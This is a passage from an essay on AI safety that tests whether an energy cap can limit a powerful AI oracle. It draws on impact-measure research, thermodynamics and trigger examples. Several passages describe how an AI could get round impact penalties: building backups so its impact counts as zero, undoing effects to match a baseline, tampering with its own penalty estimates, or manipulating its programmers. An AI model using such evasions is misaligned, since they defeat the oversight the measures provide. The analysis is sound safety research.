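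Counting only predictable changes has its own risk. Arbital asks whether it would then be acceptable to release poison into the environment as long as nobody knew who would be hurt. A rule about expected totals handles that example, since the expected number of victims rises even if nobody can identify them. The rule works less well when the system is a poor forecaster, because the less the system can foresee, the less energy it will count against its own limit.

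The proposer's second answer is weaker. Every safety measure fails in some environment, but it matters how common those environments are and whether the system could bring one about. The example of the two trucks does not depend on a pathological environment.

### What counts as doing nothing

The baseline rule also needs a definition of inaction. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) tested how much that definition matters by training simple agents in small simulated grid worlds. Each agent earned points for a task and lost points for changing the world relative to a baseline. The penalties measured changes in what the agent could still reach or achieve, not energy, but the same baselines can be applied directly to energy use.

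The simplest baseline is the state of the world when the system starts. In one of the grid worlds, a dish of sushi moves along a conveyor belt towards a hungry customer, and the agent earns points for reaching a goal square. With the starting state as the baseline, two of the three types of penalty led the agent to take the dish off the belt, because the customer eating it would have counted as a change. An energy limit with this baseline would be absurd, because all the fuel that anyone burned after the system started would count against it. At 20 terawatts, humanity uses 100 kWh in about 18 microseconds.

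Another baseline is the world as it would now be if the system had done nothing from the beginning. Krakovna and colleagues tested this with a vase on a belt, which breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earned 50 points for taking the vase off. With five of the eight versions of the penalty, the agent collected the points and then put the vase back so that it would break, as it would have without the agent. The delivery system would do the equivalent if it sent its truck and then stopped somebody else's.

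The baseline that worked best compares each action with doing nothing at that step. The agent is penalized for a change once, when it makes the change, and gains nothing by undoing it later. With this baseline, agents trained with any of the eight versions of the penalty left the vase in safety, and none interfered with the sushi.

That baseline can miss delayed effects. If the system orders a truck today and the truck leaves tomorrow, today's comparison shows no difference in diesel use. Tomorrow's shows none either, because by then the truck will leave even if the system does nothing. Krakovna and colleagues solved this by simulating the world forward with and without the action and comparing the two over time. They could do so because they had a perfect model of the grid, but nobody has a perfect model of the freight industry.

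Judging an agent's actions against inaction can fail when inaction would be a disaster. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. An energy limit could fail in the same way for a system that keeps a fuel depot from catching fire. Doing nothing would release millions of kilowatt-hours, and the energy involved in almost anything else the system did would look small by comparison.

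Armstrong and Levinstein use a different definition, under which doing nothing means that the AI was never switched on. To give that event a real probability, they suggest sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. They note that if the signal failed, people would probably try to switch the AI on again. The baseline would then include the system it was supposed to leave out.

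Other AI systems cause a similar problem. Suppose two delivery systems will each order the truck if the other fails to. If either system were absent, the truck would still go, so each system's change from the baseline is zero and the 1,500 kWh counts against neither. Arbital, which credits the observation to Armstrong, adds that a system could create this situation itself by building a backup. The problem of the helper from the 2012 discussion therefore also arises under the baseline rule. Counting the backup's later effects against the system when it builds the backup would fix this, but the system would then have to plan its impact across many tasks. Arbital raises the concern that it would then start to control the weather, or its own programmers, to limit the impact counted against it later.

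Armstrong and Levinstein use the same gap for a beneficial purpose. They imagine aiming a laser at an asteroid heading for Earth. One AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical one, and each measures its own impact by assuming the other is switched off. The laser would miss with only one correct coordinate, so each AI calculates that its contribution has almost no impact, even though together they deflect the asteroid. Each would also calculate almost no impact if the target were a city.

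### Energy as one variable among billions

By this point an energy limit has become a general measure of impact. Armstrong and Levinstein set out such a measure in full. Their AI maximises

U = u − μR

where u is its score on the task, R is its impact on the world, and μ sets how heavily impact counts. They describe the world by a long list of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the South Pole at night and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange. To hold back a superintelligent system, they think, the list would need millions if not billions of entries. One version of R is then

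R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

X means that the AI is switched on, and ¬X means that it is not. V is one complete set of values for the variables, and P is the probability of that set. The formula takes the largest difference over all possible sets, so the penalty is small only if switching on the AI makes no outcome much more or less likely.

Both the influence rule and the baseline rule require this comparison between a world with the AI and a world without it. Anyone who could make the comparison for energy could also make it for other things, and would have good reason to. For example, a variable for what the hospital receives would detect the swapped trucks, which energy misses. The case for energy was that one quantity could replace a long list of variables, but a limit that has to cover effects on the rest of the world needs that list again.

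Armstrong and Levinstein's list of variables can include the electricity consumption of the whole county, provided that the AI's share is too small to distinguish from noise. It cannot include the AI's own consumption, because that reveals too directly whether the AI is on. Their measure of impact therefore has to leave out the one quantity that the meter rule measures.

The wider rules also do without a power meter, whose reading does not come from the system it measures. In Armstrong and Levinstein's design, the AI itself calculates the penalty R from its own probability estimates, which they list among the unsolved problems. If the AI modified the part of itself that makes the estimates, or if changing the inputs to that part changed what R meant, the penalty might no longer measure what its designers intended.

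The meter rule is therefore the only one of the three that is practical to enforce, and other restrictions have to deal with the system's effects. One participant in the 2012 discussion suggested such a restriction, arguing that many questions need only computing power, perhaps with access to more or less static information, and that confining a system to these did not seem difficult. A system that cannot place orders, hire people or start programs elsewhere has few ways to use energy that its own meter does not measure.

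The AI's answer, which for the delivery system is the order for the truck, would remain outside the limit. In one of their designs, Armstrong and Levinstein exclude the content of the AI's message from the penalty, because otherwise the AI could not say anything useful. They warn that the message can still be very dangerous.

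## What information costs in energy and what it can do

The delivery system sends out its truck by sending a message, and the meter doesn't record the diesel the truck burns. A defender of the energy cap can reply that messages are physical too. Storing and processing information takes free energy, so the cap also limits how much information a system can hold and send. Physicists took about a century to work out how far this is true.

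### An engine that runs on one bit

In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that guards a trapdoor between two chambers of gas at the same temperature. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other, so one chamber warms, the other cools, and the temperature difference can run an engine. Maxwell's "demon" would create free energy without doing any work. If anyone could build one, a system could get around any cap on free energy by converting heat from the air in the room into as much work as it needed.

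The demon succeeds because it knows which molecules are coming. A trapdoor that works by itself would fail, because it would have to be so small that the molecules hitting it would shake it open and shut at random.

In 1929, Leo Szilard reduced Maxwell's demon to its simplest form, now called Szilard's engine. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (de Oliveira Junior, Brask and Chaves, 2025) goes through the engine step by step.

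1. A single molecule flies around in a box of volume V, whose walls have the temperature T.
2. The demon looks to see which half of the box the molecule is in. The answer is one bit of information.
3. The demon slides a thin partition into the middle and attaches a weight to it, on the side where the molecule's pushing will lift it.
4. The molecule slowly pushes the partition to the end of the box. The energy it gives up to the weight comes back to it as heat from the walls.
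5. The demon takes the partition out, and the molecule has the whole box to itself again.

The pressure of one molecule in a volume v is kT/v, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Adding up the work as the volume grows from V/2 to V gives

W = ∫ (kT/v) dv = kT ln 2

At 300 kelvins that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The same formula applied to the mole of gas that did 1,730 joules of work by doubling its volume, and dividing 1,730 by the 6 × 10²³ molecules in a mole gives the same 2.9 × 10⁻²¹. But the gas ended up in a larger volume, so it could not repeat the process. Szilard's molecule is back where it started, so the demon can keep running the cycle, turning a little of the room's heat into work each time.

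### Why the demon gains nothing

The accepted explanation is that the energy the demon needs to erase information offsets this work. Szilard had suspected that the offset came from measuring the molecule's position. The accepted explanation grew out of the study of computers. In 1961, Rolf Landauer asked how much heat a computer has to give off, and found a minimum for erasing information.

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) explains the minimum heat released by erasing one bit, using a memory with two states, 0 and 1. If both states are equally likely, the memory's entropy is k ln 2. Resetting it to 0 leaves only one possible state, so its entropy falls to zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2 of entropy, which at temperature T means at least kT ln 2 of heat. This minimum, called the Landauer bound, holds whatever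 the memory is made of and applies to every operation whose output does not determine its input.

The physicist Charles Bennett used the bound to explain what is wrong with the demon. Oliver Penrose reached the same conclusion independently, according to *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014). The demon can record the molecule's position in a blank memory with no minimum energy requirement. After the cycle, the memory holds a 0 or a 1 at random, and the demon has to erase it before storing the next measurement. Erasing it takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, which is as much as the engine delivered. A demon with a large stock of blank memory can postpone this erasure, but it is then using up the blank memory as fuel.

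This means the claim that no process yields more free energy than it takes in still holds. It also means that using information takes energy, at least in theory.

### Two experiments with microscopic beads

Toyabe, Sagawa and colleagues (2010), in *Information heat engine*, built a working engine of Szilard's kind. They fixed a pair of joined polystyrene beads, each 287 nanometres across, to a glass surface under water by a single point, so that the pair could rotate but not drift away. Collisions with water molecules kept turning it at random. Electric fields made turning one way slightly harder than the other, so the beads behaved like something jiggling about on a spiral staircase and, left alone, worked their way down.

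A camera recorded the angle of the beads every 44 milliseconds. If a chance movement had carried them into a favourable position, a computer switched the field, which in effect put a block behind them. Otherwise it did nothing. When the computer reacted within 1.1 milliseconds, the beads climbed the staircase. On average they gained 0.062 kT more free energy per cycle than the switching supplied as work. The information from each measurement could yield at most 0.22 kT, so the engine converted 28% of that maximum into free energy. When the computer reacted too slowly, the beads had already moved, so the information was out of date and they went down again.

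The equipment that acted as the demon used far more energy than the experiment gained, which was about 2.6 × 10⁻²² joules per cycle. If the computer and camera drew 100 watts, they used 4.4 joules per cycle, more than 10²² times as much.

Bérut and his colleagues tested the other half of the theory, the energy needed to erase information, and published their first results in 2012. Their memory was a glass bead with a radius of one micrometre, floating in water and held by a laser that jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second. The left spot meant 0 and the right spot meant 1. At full laser power, the bead would have stayed in one spot for about 50 minutes on average.

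To erase the bit, the experimenters turned the laser down until the bead could cross between the spots fairly easily. They moved the cell sideways, so that the water dragged the bead to the left wherever it had started, and turned the laser up again. They repeated this a few hundred times at each setting and calculated the heat from the bead's path.

Slower erasures released less heat. Their fit gave about 1.5 kT when the drag lasted 10 seconds, about 1.0 kT when it lasted 30 seconds, and 0.72 kT for infinitely slow erasure. The Landauer bound is 0.693 kT. Single runs sometimes released less than that because the water happened to push the bead the right way, but the bound applies only to the average.

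One weakness of the experiment was that the bead did not always end up on the left, and the minimum work for a partial erasure is lower than for a complete one. To address this, the team chose forces that worked at least 95% of the time and averaged only over the successful runs, which is an approximation. *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* describes a second experiment, in which a particle was held in a virtual trap made by constantly measuring and correcting its position. It also found that erasing takes work. Physicists have since worked on quantum versions, such as the one in *Experimental Demonstration of a Measurement-Feedback Quantum Information Engine* (2026).

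So the physics behind the defender's reply is sound. Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, goes further and argues that an agent's power supply limits what it can represent and do. An agent with power P can erase at most P/(kT ln 2) bits a second, and Li postulates that no change in the agent's understanding of the world can be more complex than this limit allows. At 100 watts and room temperature, the limit is about 3.5 × 10²² bits a second.

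That limits complexity, but a decision can have serious consequences without being complex. When the delivery system swapped a truckload of medicine with a truckload of furniture, it chose between two possible assignments, which takes a single bit.

### A gigabyte as fuel

Someone who knows the state of a memory can use it as fuel, by letting its bits become random one at a time and collecting up to kT ln 2 from each. A gigabyte is 8 × 10⁹ bits, so at room temperature it is worth

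8 × 10⁹ × 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹ J

This energy would lift a one-milligram grain of sand by about two thousandths of a millimetre. The amount is the same whether the gigabyte holds a thousand novels or the design of a jet engine.

A 256-bit encryption key is worth about 7 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, and it may open a bank's payment system or the controls of a power station. Another 256 random bits that open nothing are worth exactly as much. The key is also a random string, so the two can't be told apart by their physical properties, only by whether a lock somewhere accepts them.

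An energy cap limits how much information a system can process. In *Photons = Tokens*, Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov (2026) put the electricity for one token at about 0.0005 watt-hours, vastly more than the Landauer bound. At that rate, the 100 kWh budget covers 200 million tokens, or about 150 million words, but the oracle can print the key in one line.

### What one bit of measurement can do

Control theory has an exact result about how far a bit can go. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compare two ways of controlling something. An open-loop controller acts without looking, like a hand brake. A closed-loop controller measures first and then chooses what to do. Control, in their account, requires reducing the entropy of the thing controlled, which here means uncertainty about its state, counted in bits. They proved that

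ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I

The entropy reduction a controller can achieve is limited by ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I, where ΔH(closed) is the reduction it can achieve by measuring first, ΔH(open) is the most it could achieve without measuring, and I is the information it gets from the measurement. Each bit of information therefore allows at most one extra bit of entropy reduction.

Suppose the truck with the medicine is equally likely to be heading for the hospital or the shop, and the controller can only leave it alone or send it to the other address. Redirecting the truck without knowing where it is heading leaves its destination as uncertain as before. If the controller first finds out where the truck is heading, it can redirect it when necessary and ensure that it reaches the hospital. This one-bit measurement removes one bit of uncertainty, the most the theorem allows. A measurement that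 is wrong 10% of the time supplies only 0.53 bits, so the controller can remove at most 0.53 bits of uncertainty.

The theorem also applies to chaotic systems, where uncertainty grows by itself and the controller has to remove it as fast as it appears. Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* uses the example of the logistic map, a simple formula that produces chaotic behaviour. At one typical setting, the map adds about 0.59 bits of uncertainty per step. A controller that measures at least that much per step can hold the map's output close to a chosen value, and in their simulations a simple controller came close to this minimum.

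The theorem supports the cap less than it first seems to. It has a version in joules, in which each bit of measurement lets a controller turn at most kT ln 2 of extra heat into work, but that version applies to a controller that, like the demon, gets all its energy from the heat around it. Touchette and Lloyd point out that their theorem does not depend on physics, and that it is connected with energy only where thermodynamics ties the entropy in question to heat.

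The truck's destination counts as one bit under the theorem, as would the destination of a toy car that could go to either end of a table. It would still count as one bit if the controller wanted the medicine to go to the shop. The count doesn't depend on the energy for the journey, which comes from the truck's diesel, or on the consequences of arriving at the wrong place.

### Measuring what information is worth to its user

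Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, try to measure what information is good for. They call information "semantic" if a system needs it to keep existing. To measure how much a system has, they compare how it does when it starts with its actual information about its surroundings and when they scramble that information but leave everything else alone. If scrambling makes the system worse at keeping itself in an orderly, low-entropy state, the difference is the value of the information.

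In their examples, rocks swapped between fields are in much the same condition a year later as if they had stayed put, so a rock has almost no valuable information about its field. The same is true of a hurricane moved for an hour to another stretch of equally warm ocean. But a bird that has hidden food for the winter cannot find its stores if it is moved to a strange forest, so it is more likely to die.

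Only some of what a system knows is useful in this way. If it has 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings, but only the 1 bit that encodes the location of food affects its survival, then its semantic information is 1 bit. Information can also have negative value, as it does for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert then compare the energy a system can gain from information with the energy needed to acquire it. A hamburger containing a million joules is in one of two places, and the system has time to visit only one. Finding out where it is takes at least kT ln 2, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Without that bit, the system picks the wrong place half the time and loses 500,000 joules on average. The bit's benefit is therefore about 10²⁶ times the minimum energy needed to acquire it.

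Kolchinsky and Wolpert also simulated a creature that looks for food in one of five places in a row, starting from the middle. It knows exactly where the food is, which takes 2.32 bits of information. Only 1.37 of these are semantic, because the creature can reach food in any of the three middle places without moving and so has no need to tell them apart. The information improves its survival by 22.1 bits, about 9.5 times the 2.32 bits required. That ratio depends on the details of a very small model. They write that, in general, information may carry "an arbitrarily large benefit", for example by pointing to a large source of free energy or to a danger.

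Survival is the wrong measure for an oracle, which may have no need to preserve itself. The method would work with another measure, such as the harm that follows from an answer. One would compare what happens when people receive the real answer with what happens when they receive a scrambled one. But that requires predicting a world that never comes about. The baseline rule failed because it required the same kind of prediction, and measuring energy use does not provide it.

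### Routing forty thousand ships

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, give shipping as an industrial-scale example. More than 40,000 ships of 10,000 tons or more are at sea at any moment. Computing the best route for each, given the weather, would take tens of thousands of kilowatt-hours. On the routes people choose instead, the ships burn tens of thousands of extra tons of heavy fuel oil.

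A tonne of that oil holds about 11,000 kWh. Taking 30,000 for both figures gives:

| | All ships | Per ship |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 30,000 kWh | 0.75 kWh |
| Fuel saved | 30,000 tonnes | 0.75 tonnes |
| Energy in that fuel | 330 million kWh | about 8,250 kWh |

The control gain is about 11,000. "Tens of thousands" could mean 10,000 to 90,000, so the gain could be anywhere from 1,200 to 100,000. Zhu and Zhu do not give a source or calculation for either figure, or say over what period the ships waste the fuel. The claim is plausible if the period is a day, because the world's ships burn very roughly 800,000 tonnes a day and 30,000 tonnes would be a saving of about 4%.

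At 0.75 kWh per ship, the oracle's 100 kWh would be enough to route about 130 ships, saving about 1.1 million kWh of fuel. A route of fifty positions, each given by a latitude and a longitude, fits into 400 bytes. Used as fuel, those bytes would yield about 10⁻¹⁷ joules.

Zhu and Zhu use the example to argue for more computing, because they say it saves far more energy than it uses. The same calculation matters to someone writing a cap because it also applies to harmful uses. A system could use about the same 30,000 kWh to compute bad routes that waste fuel or make 40,000 ships arrive late. In either case, the shipowners would supply the rest of the energy, which they would have bought anyway.

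### Copies

Unlike energy, information can be shared without giving it up. If the oracle gives away 40 kWh of its 100 kWh budget, it has 60 kWh left. If it shares a route or a key, it keeps its own copy and each recipient has one too.

Thermodynamics allows this because copying does not create any free energy. A copy needs a blank memory, which could already be used as fuel to yield kT ln 2 of work per bit. After copying, the memory holds a known string instead of known zeros, so it can still yield the same amount of work. The copy does add a second place from which someone can use the key.

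In practice, copying uses more energy than the theory requires, but still very little. A solid-state drive that draws 5 watts and writes a gigabyte a second uses 5 joules per gigabyte, so 100 kWh is enough to copy a gigabyte 72 million times. The oracle does not need to supply this energy, because once it has printed its answer, its readers can make the copies on their own machines.

No process can turn one unit of fuel into two, but useful information can be copied repeatedly without breaking any physical law. The exchange rates that protect a free-energy cap therefore do not constrain information in the same way.

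### Knowledge that somebody else has paid for

The best reply to this argument is that somebody has to find the information first. Knowing a 256-bit key takes almost no energy, but finding it by trial and error would take up to 2²⁵⁶ guesses, or about 10⁷⁷. If each guess erases one bit, 100 kWh at the Landauer bound is enough for about 10²⁹ guesses, which would cover one part in 10⁴⁸ of the possible keys. Perfectly reversible computing could in principle avoid the bound, but nobody can build a machine that comes close. An energy cap is therefore a serious obstacle to a system that has to discover everything for itself.

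Few systems are in that position. If an employee has left the key in a text file, the oracle can read it using perhaps a hundred joules. Almost everything else a system might need to know takes similarly little energy to read, because chemists have already done the experiments, engineers have tested the designs, hydrographers have charted the seas, and all of them have published the results. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's theory allows for this, since the environment, or an outside agent who set things up beforehand, may supply the free energy needed to acquire the information.

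A language model gets much of this knowledge from training. Litowitz and colleagues describe training as compressing existing human text into a form that answers questions. A training run may use tens of gigawatt-hours, but it happens only once. If a run took 50 gigawatt-hours and the model gave 100 billion replies, each reply's share would be half a watt-hour. Even if the cap included that share, the oracle could still give more than 100,000 short replies.

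*Information Thermodynamics of Agents* (Fiderer, Barth and colleagues, 2025) calculates how much work an agent can extract from its environment by processing information. The agent has one memory that it can rewrite and another that it can only read, which holds its rules of behaviour, much as DNA does for an animal. The paper assumes that the read-only memory also contains a full statistical description of the environment. Here too, built-in knowledge adds nothing to the energy the agent needs to run, because the agent never erases any of it.

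No one could work out how much energy went into discovering everything a system knows, including the energy used by chemists' laboratories and surveyors' ships. The total would also be useless for safety, because a fertiliser recipe and a nerve gas recipe may have taken about the same amount of energy to discover. Counting that energy would exceed any sensible budget before the system had answered a question, as would counting the energy used to make the oracle's chips.

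Just as the remedy for equipment was a list of the machines the system may use, the remedy for information is a list of what it may read and a limit on how many bits it may send out. An answer of n bits selects one of 2ⁿ possible messages. If the system can only say yes or no, the people asking can consider both answers beforehand. With 20 bits there are about a million possible answers, which a program might still check in advance. A page of English carries at least 2,000 bits, and no one can check 2²⁰⁰⁰ messages in advance, so somebody has to judge the page after it arrives.

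## How small triggers release large stores of energy

Control gain, the energy released divided by the energy used to release it, was about six million for the truck order and about 11,000 for the ships' routes. The measure also covers energy that an action only redirects, which can matter just as much. A motor that moves a set of railway points uses perhaps 500 watts for four seconds, or 2,000 joules. A 2,000-tonne goods train crossing those points at 20 metres a second carries 4 × 10⁸ joules, slightly more than the oracle's whole 100 kWh. Moving the points adds no energy to the train but determines which track it takes, so the control gain is about 200,000.

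The accounting boundary determines whether the train's energy counts against a cap. It has no effect on how large the gain can be.

### Why the second law sets no ceiling

Robert Mayer, a German physician and one of the founders of thermodynamics, wrote an essay in 1876 about processes that start only when something triggers them. He called this triggering *Auslösung*, or release. The examples in Mayer's *Sobre a Deflagração* (2023), a Portuguese translation of the essay, include a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen, which does not react until a spark sets it off, and a gun, which fires when a finger presses lightly on the trigger.

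These examples seem to conflict with the principle that had made Mayer's reputation, that a cause equals its effect: if c causes e, then c = e. He answered that the word "cause" has two meanings. When motion turns into heat, the motion is used up and heat replaces it at a fixed rate. When a finger fires a gun, the finger's energy doesn't turn into the bullet's energy, and no fixed rate connects the two. Mayer concluded that release lies outside mathematics altogether. That goes too far, since we can measure both energies and calculate their ratio. But he was right that this ratio isn't the same in every case, and a cap on free energy relies on a fixed one.

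The second law does limit the total. Suppose a trigger spends free energy e, and the store it opens can give up free energy F. The work W that comes out cannot exceed what the two held between them:

W ≤ F + e

Dividing by e gives the limit on the gain:

W/e ≤ 1 + F/e

The second law does not relate the free energy F held in a store to the energy e of the trigger that releases it, so it sets no limit on the gain, F/e. A larger store or a smaller trigger gives a larger gain. The trigger creates no free energy, because the store already held all that is released.

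A trigger has to overcome whatever is holding the energy back. If a one-tonne boulder sits in a hollow one centimetre deep at the edge of a 100-metre cliff, lifting it out takes about 98 joules, and the fall releases 981,000, or 10,000 times as much. If the hollow were a metre deep, the fall would release only 100 times the energy of the lift. The depth of the hollow doesn't depend on the height of the cliff. Similarly, the molecules in wood need a burst of heat before they will react with oxygen, but the reaction then releases more than enough heat to start neighbouring molecules reacting.

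The energy barrier that holds a store shut has a physical minimum, because random jolts of heat would soon open the store if the barrier were very low. A microscopic latch that receives 10¹² jolts a second needs a barrier of about 45 kT to stay closed for a year on average. At room temperature that is 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, far too little to make a practical difference to a cap on free energy.

### The stone, the dog and the missing letter

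The anthropologist Gregory Bateson used the same distinction to separate communication from mechanics. He wrote in *Mind and Nature* that a kicked stone moves with the energy of the kick, whereas a kicked dog responds with energy from its own metabolism.

A kick that sends a half-kilogram stone off at ten metres a second gives it about 25 joules, which is all the energy the stone gets. A dog that receives the same kick may use about 15,000 joules running for a minute. Bateson describes two energy systems in such cases, one that opens a tap and another that flows through it. The hand only opens the tap, while pumps or gravity push the water.

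The trigger may even use no energy. In *Form, Substance, and Difference*, Bateson (1970) notes that failing to write a letter can bring an angry reply, and that failing to file a tax form prompts tax officials to act, using energy from their own food. Because the trigger uses zero energy in these cases, the control gain has no finite value.

This matters for a cap, which can only count what a system does. Suppose a chemical plant has a valve that opens unless an AI system sends an all-clear signal every minute. The system can open the valve by staying silent. The valve will also open when the system's 100 kWh runs out, because the signal will stop. Whoever sets a cap with an automatic cutoff therefore needs to check first that stopping the system won't cause anything dangerous.

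### From a match to an industrial motor

Burning a wooden match releases about 1,000 joules. Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the chemical energy in plant matter at around 10⁸ joules for an average square metre of land, or 10¹² joules per hectare. A fire in dry forest often burns the litter, twigs and undergrowth but leaves most of the trunks standing, so it might release a tenth of that energy, or 10¹¹ joules per hectare. If one match burned a hectare, the control gain would be 10⁸, and the energy released would be about 280 times the oracle's budget.

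The gain, which is the energy a fire releases divided by the energy of the match that lit it, depends very little on the match. If the fire spreads to a thousand hectares, the gain is 10¹¹. If it has rained all week, the match goes out and the gain is close to zero. A language model uses 900 joules (a quarter of a watt-hour) to write a short reply, nearly as much energy as the match releases. An energy cap low enough to rule out the match would therefore leave an AI system with enough for a short reply at most.

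Someone also has to strike the match, which takes perhaps 0.1 joules of rubbing. That step has a gain of 10,000, since it releases 1,000 joules. The two gains multiply, so the gain from the hand to the forest is 10¹². In general, if each stage releases the energy that sets off the next one,

total gain = (E₁/E₀) × (E₂/E₁) × … × (Eₙ/Eₙ₋₁) = Eₙ/E₀

where E₀ is the energy spent at the start and Eₙ the energy released at the last stage.

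Engineers build such chains on purpose. A relay is a switch worked by an electromagnet: a small current in a coil pulls a contact shut, and a larger current flows through the contact. A transistor does the same job without moving parts. A computer chip that starts a large motor might use one transistor and two relays:

| Stage | Power controlling it | What it switches on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
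| Transistor | 0.0036 W | the coil of a small relay, 0.36 W | 100 |
| Small relay | 0.36 W | the coil of a large relay, 36 W | 100 |
| Large relay | 36 W | a motor, 36,000 W | 1,000 |

The total gain is ten million. The oracle's 100 kWh would keep that transistor on for about 3,200 years. Adding a stage doesn't change how much energy the first one uses, because each relay has its own source of energy, as Bateson notes of digital computers.

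Some chains work only once. Bateson describes a simple gun as a series of stages in which the trigger frees a spring-driven hammer, the hammer sets off a percussion cap, and the cap lights the main charge. Someone must then reload the gun. The motor, however, can restart as soon as it stops, as long as the power station is running, so a limit on free energy that allows one start will usually allow thousands.

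### The blackout of August 2003

In electricity grids, the gain from a trigger depends heavily on the grid's condition. On 14 August 2003, a failure that began in northern Ohio cut off power to about 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario, Canada. A joint US-Canadian task force later reconstructed the sequence of events.

- At 1:31 pm, a generating unit near Cleveland shut down, which left the area more dependent on power from elsewhere.
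- At 2:14 pm, the alarm software of the local utility, FirstEnergy, stopped working. The operators did not notice.
- At 3:05 pm, a 345,000-volt line sagged into a tree and switched off. It was carrying only 44% of its rated load.
- At 3:32 and 3:41 pm, two more such lines touched trees and switched off, at 88% and 93% of their ratings. Their load moved to smaller lines, which began to fail as well.
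- Just before 4:06 pm, a protective relay disconnected another 345,000-volt line, known as Sammis–Star. The line was badly overloaded, and the relay reacted as it would have to a short circuit.

The failure then spread across the region in about seven minutes. It shut down more than 500 generating units and interrupted about 61,800 megawatts of demand.

The signal that opens a high-voltage circuit breaker takes very roughly 20 joules. Losing 61,800 megawatts for an hour leaves about 62 million kWh, or 2.2 × 10¹⁴ joules, of electricity undelivered. If we count this as redirected energy, the last relay's signal had a control gain of about 10¹³.

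On most days the same signal would have had almost no effect, because operators try to run a grid so that it keeps working if any single line fails. By four o'clock the grid around Cleveland no longer had that margin. The task force found that disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron, about 2.4% of the demand that was eventually lost, could have prevented the wider blackout if done before the Sammis–Star line failed.

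Nobody intended the blackout, so it is weak evidence about what an AI system could bring about on purpose. To cause one deliberately, a system would have to find out when the grid was vulnerable and get access to the right breaker. Both are hard, and having a thousand times more energy would make neither easier.

### The false tweet of April 2013

At 1:07 pm on 23 April 2013, hackers posted from the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency, that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. Within about three minutes, the Dow Jones index fell by more than 140 points, or about 1%, and the companies in the S&P 500 index lost about $136 billion in market value. AP staff and the White House quickly denied the story, and prices recovered within a few more minutes. Many traders blamed programs that scan the news for alarming words and sell automatically.

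The hackers had first tricked their way into the account, and AP reported that its staff had received deceptive emails shortly before. Excluding that preparation, ten minutes on a 30-watt laptop would have been more than enough to write and post the message. That is five watt-hours, so the oracle's budget would cover 20,000 such posts.

The tweet's control gain is hard to estimate. The computers that handled the sell orders would have been running anyway, and a fall in share prices releases almost no energy, so the tweet may have released less energy than a burning match. It moved $136 billion because so many people and programs relied on the account, and that reliance can't be measured in units of energy.

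Control gain is therefore an unreliable guide to danger. A switch that turns on a stadium's floodlights has a very high gain and harms nobody, while a message can do a lot of damage with hardly any gain. A high gain shows only that the energy a system spends puts no upper bound on the energy its actions set in motion, but that is enough to defeat the argument that the cap limits the system's effects.

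### Energy that pays itself back

A match needs a store that is already full. Investment works without one, by spending energy on something that collects more energy later.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a plan, in one region of the world, that needs some resources but uses none of them up, and that produces new ones. A plan that needs no resources is a "free lunch". Their example of a cheap lunch is making solar panels. The formal definition requires every step to give back what it used, so a panel meets it only if a step lasts long enough for the panel to replace the resources used to make it.

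They then prove that an agent may have to take such an opportunity even in a region it cares nothing about. Suppose the extra resources from that region would make possible a plan elsewhere that beats anything the agent could do without them. Then every best strategy includes taking resources from that region. The result also holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere is larger than the most the agent could lose by disturbing it.

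Solar panels typically take roughly a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them, and they last for 25 years or more. If a system uses 100 kWh to make panels, they will yield about 100 kWh a year. If it then uses each year's yield to make more panels, its supply will double every year. After 41 doublings, the supply would exceed the 20 terawatts that humanity uses, and after 54 it would exceed all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Shortages of land, materials and factories would stop the growth long before then, but the small size of the original 100 kWh would not.

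Sunlight reaches the Earth at about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts, some 8,500 times the rate at which humanity uses energy. This delivers the oracle's whole energy budget every two billionths of a second. Benson-Tilsen and Soares estimate that each square metre of land receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day. At that rate, 36 square metres, the floor area of a large living room, receives the oracle's budget in one day.

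A cap on net use would never stop a plan that gives the system at least as much free energy as it spends. The 2012 proposal's limit on gross use does stop a system that invests free energy to get more for its own use, but not one that uses solar panels to power another machine whose electricity use isn't metered.

### What locks and guards add

People can protect dangerous stores of energy by keeping detonators away from explosives, locking control rooms and cutting firebreaks through forests. A system that can't reach a trigger can't use it to release the stored energy.

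The reply is correct, and the model behind the cheap lunch shows why. Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the model with a toy universe in which an agent can "burn" an orderly bit to gain a unit of energy, then spend that unit on changing another bit to the value it prefers. Burning a bit takes no energy, and nothing prevents it. If there is enough useful work to do elsewhere, the agent burns every bit, or all but one, in any region it is indifferent to. It would leave the region alone only if getting at the resources there took more than they were worth, which is what a lock is meant to ensure.

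But the lock then provides the protection. We can check this by changing the energy cap and seeing whether the store becomes any safer. Suppose a password of six lowercase letters protects a dam's controls, and each login attempt uses one joule. There are about 309 million such passwords, and the oracle's budget covers 360 million attempts, so it could try them all. If the controls lock out anyone who makes ten wrong guesses, the oracle gets ten guesses, even with a budget of a million kilowatt-hours.

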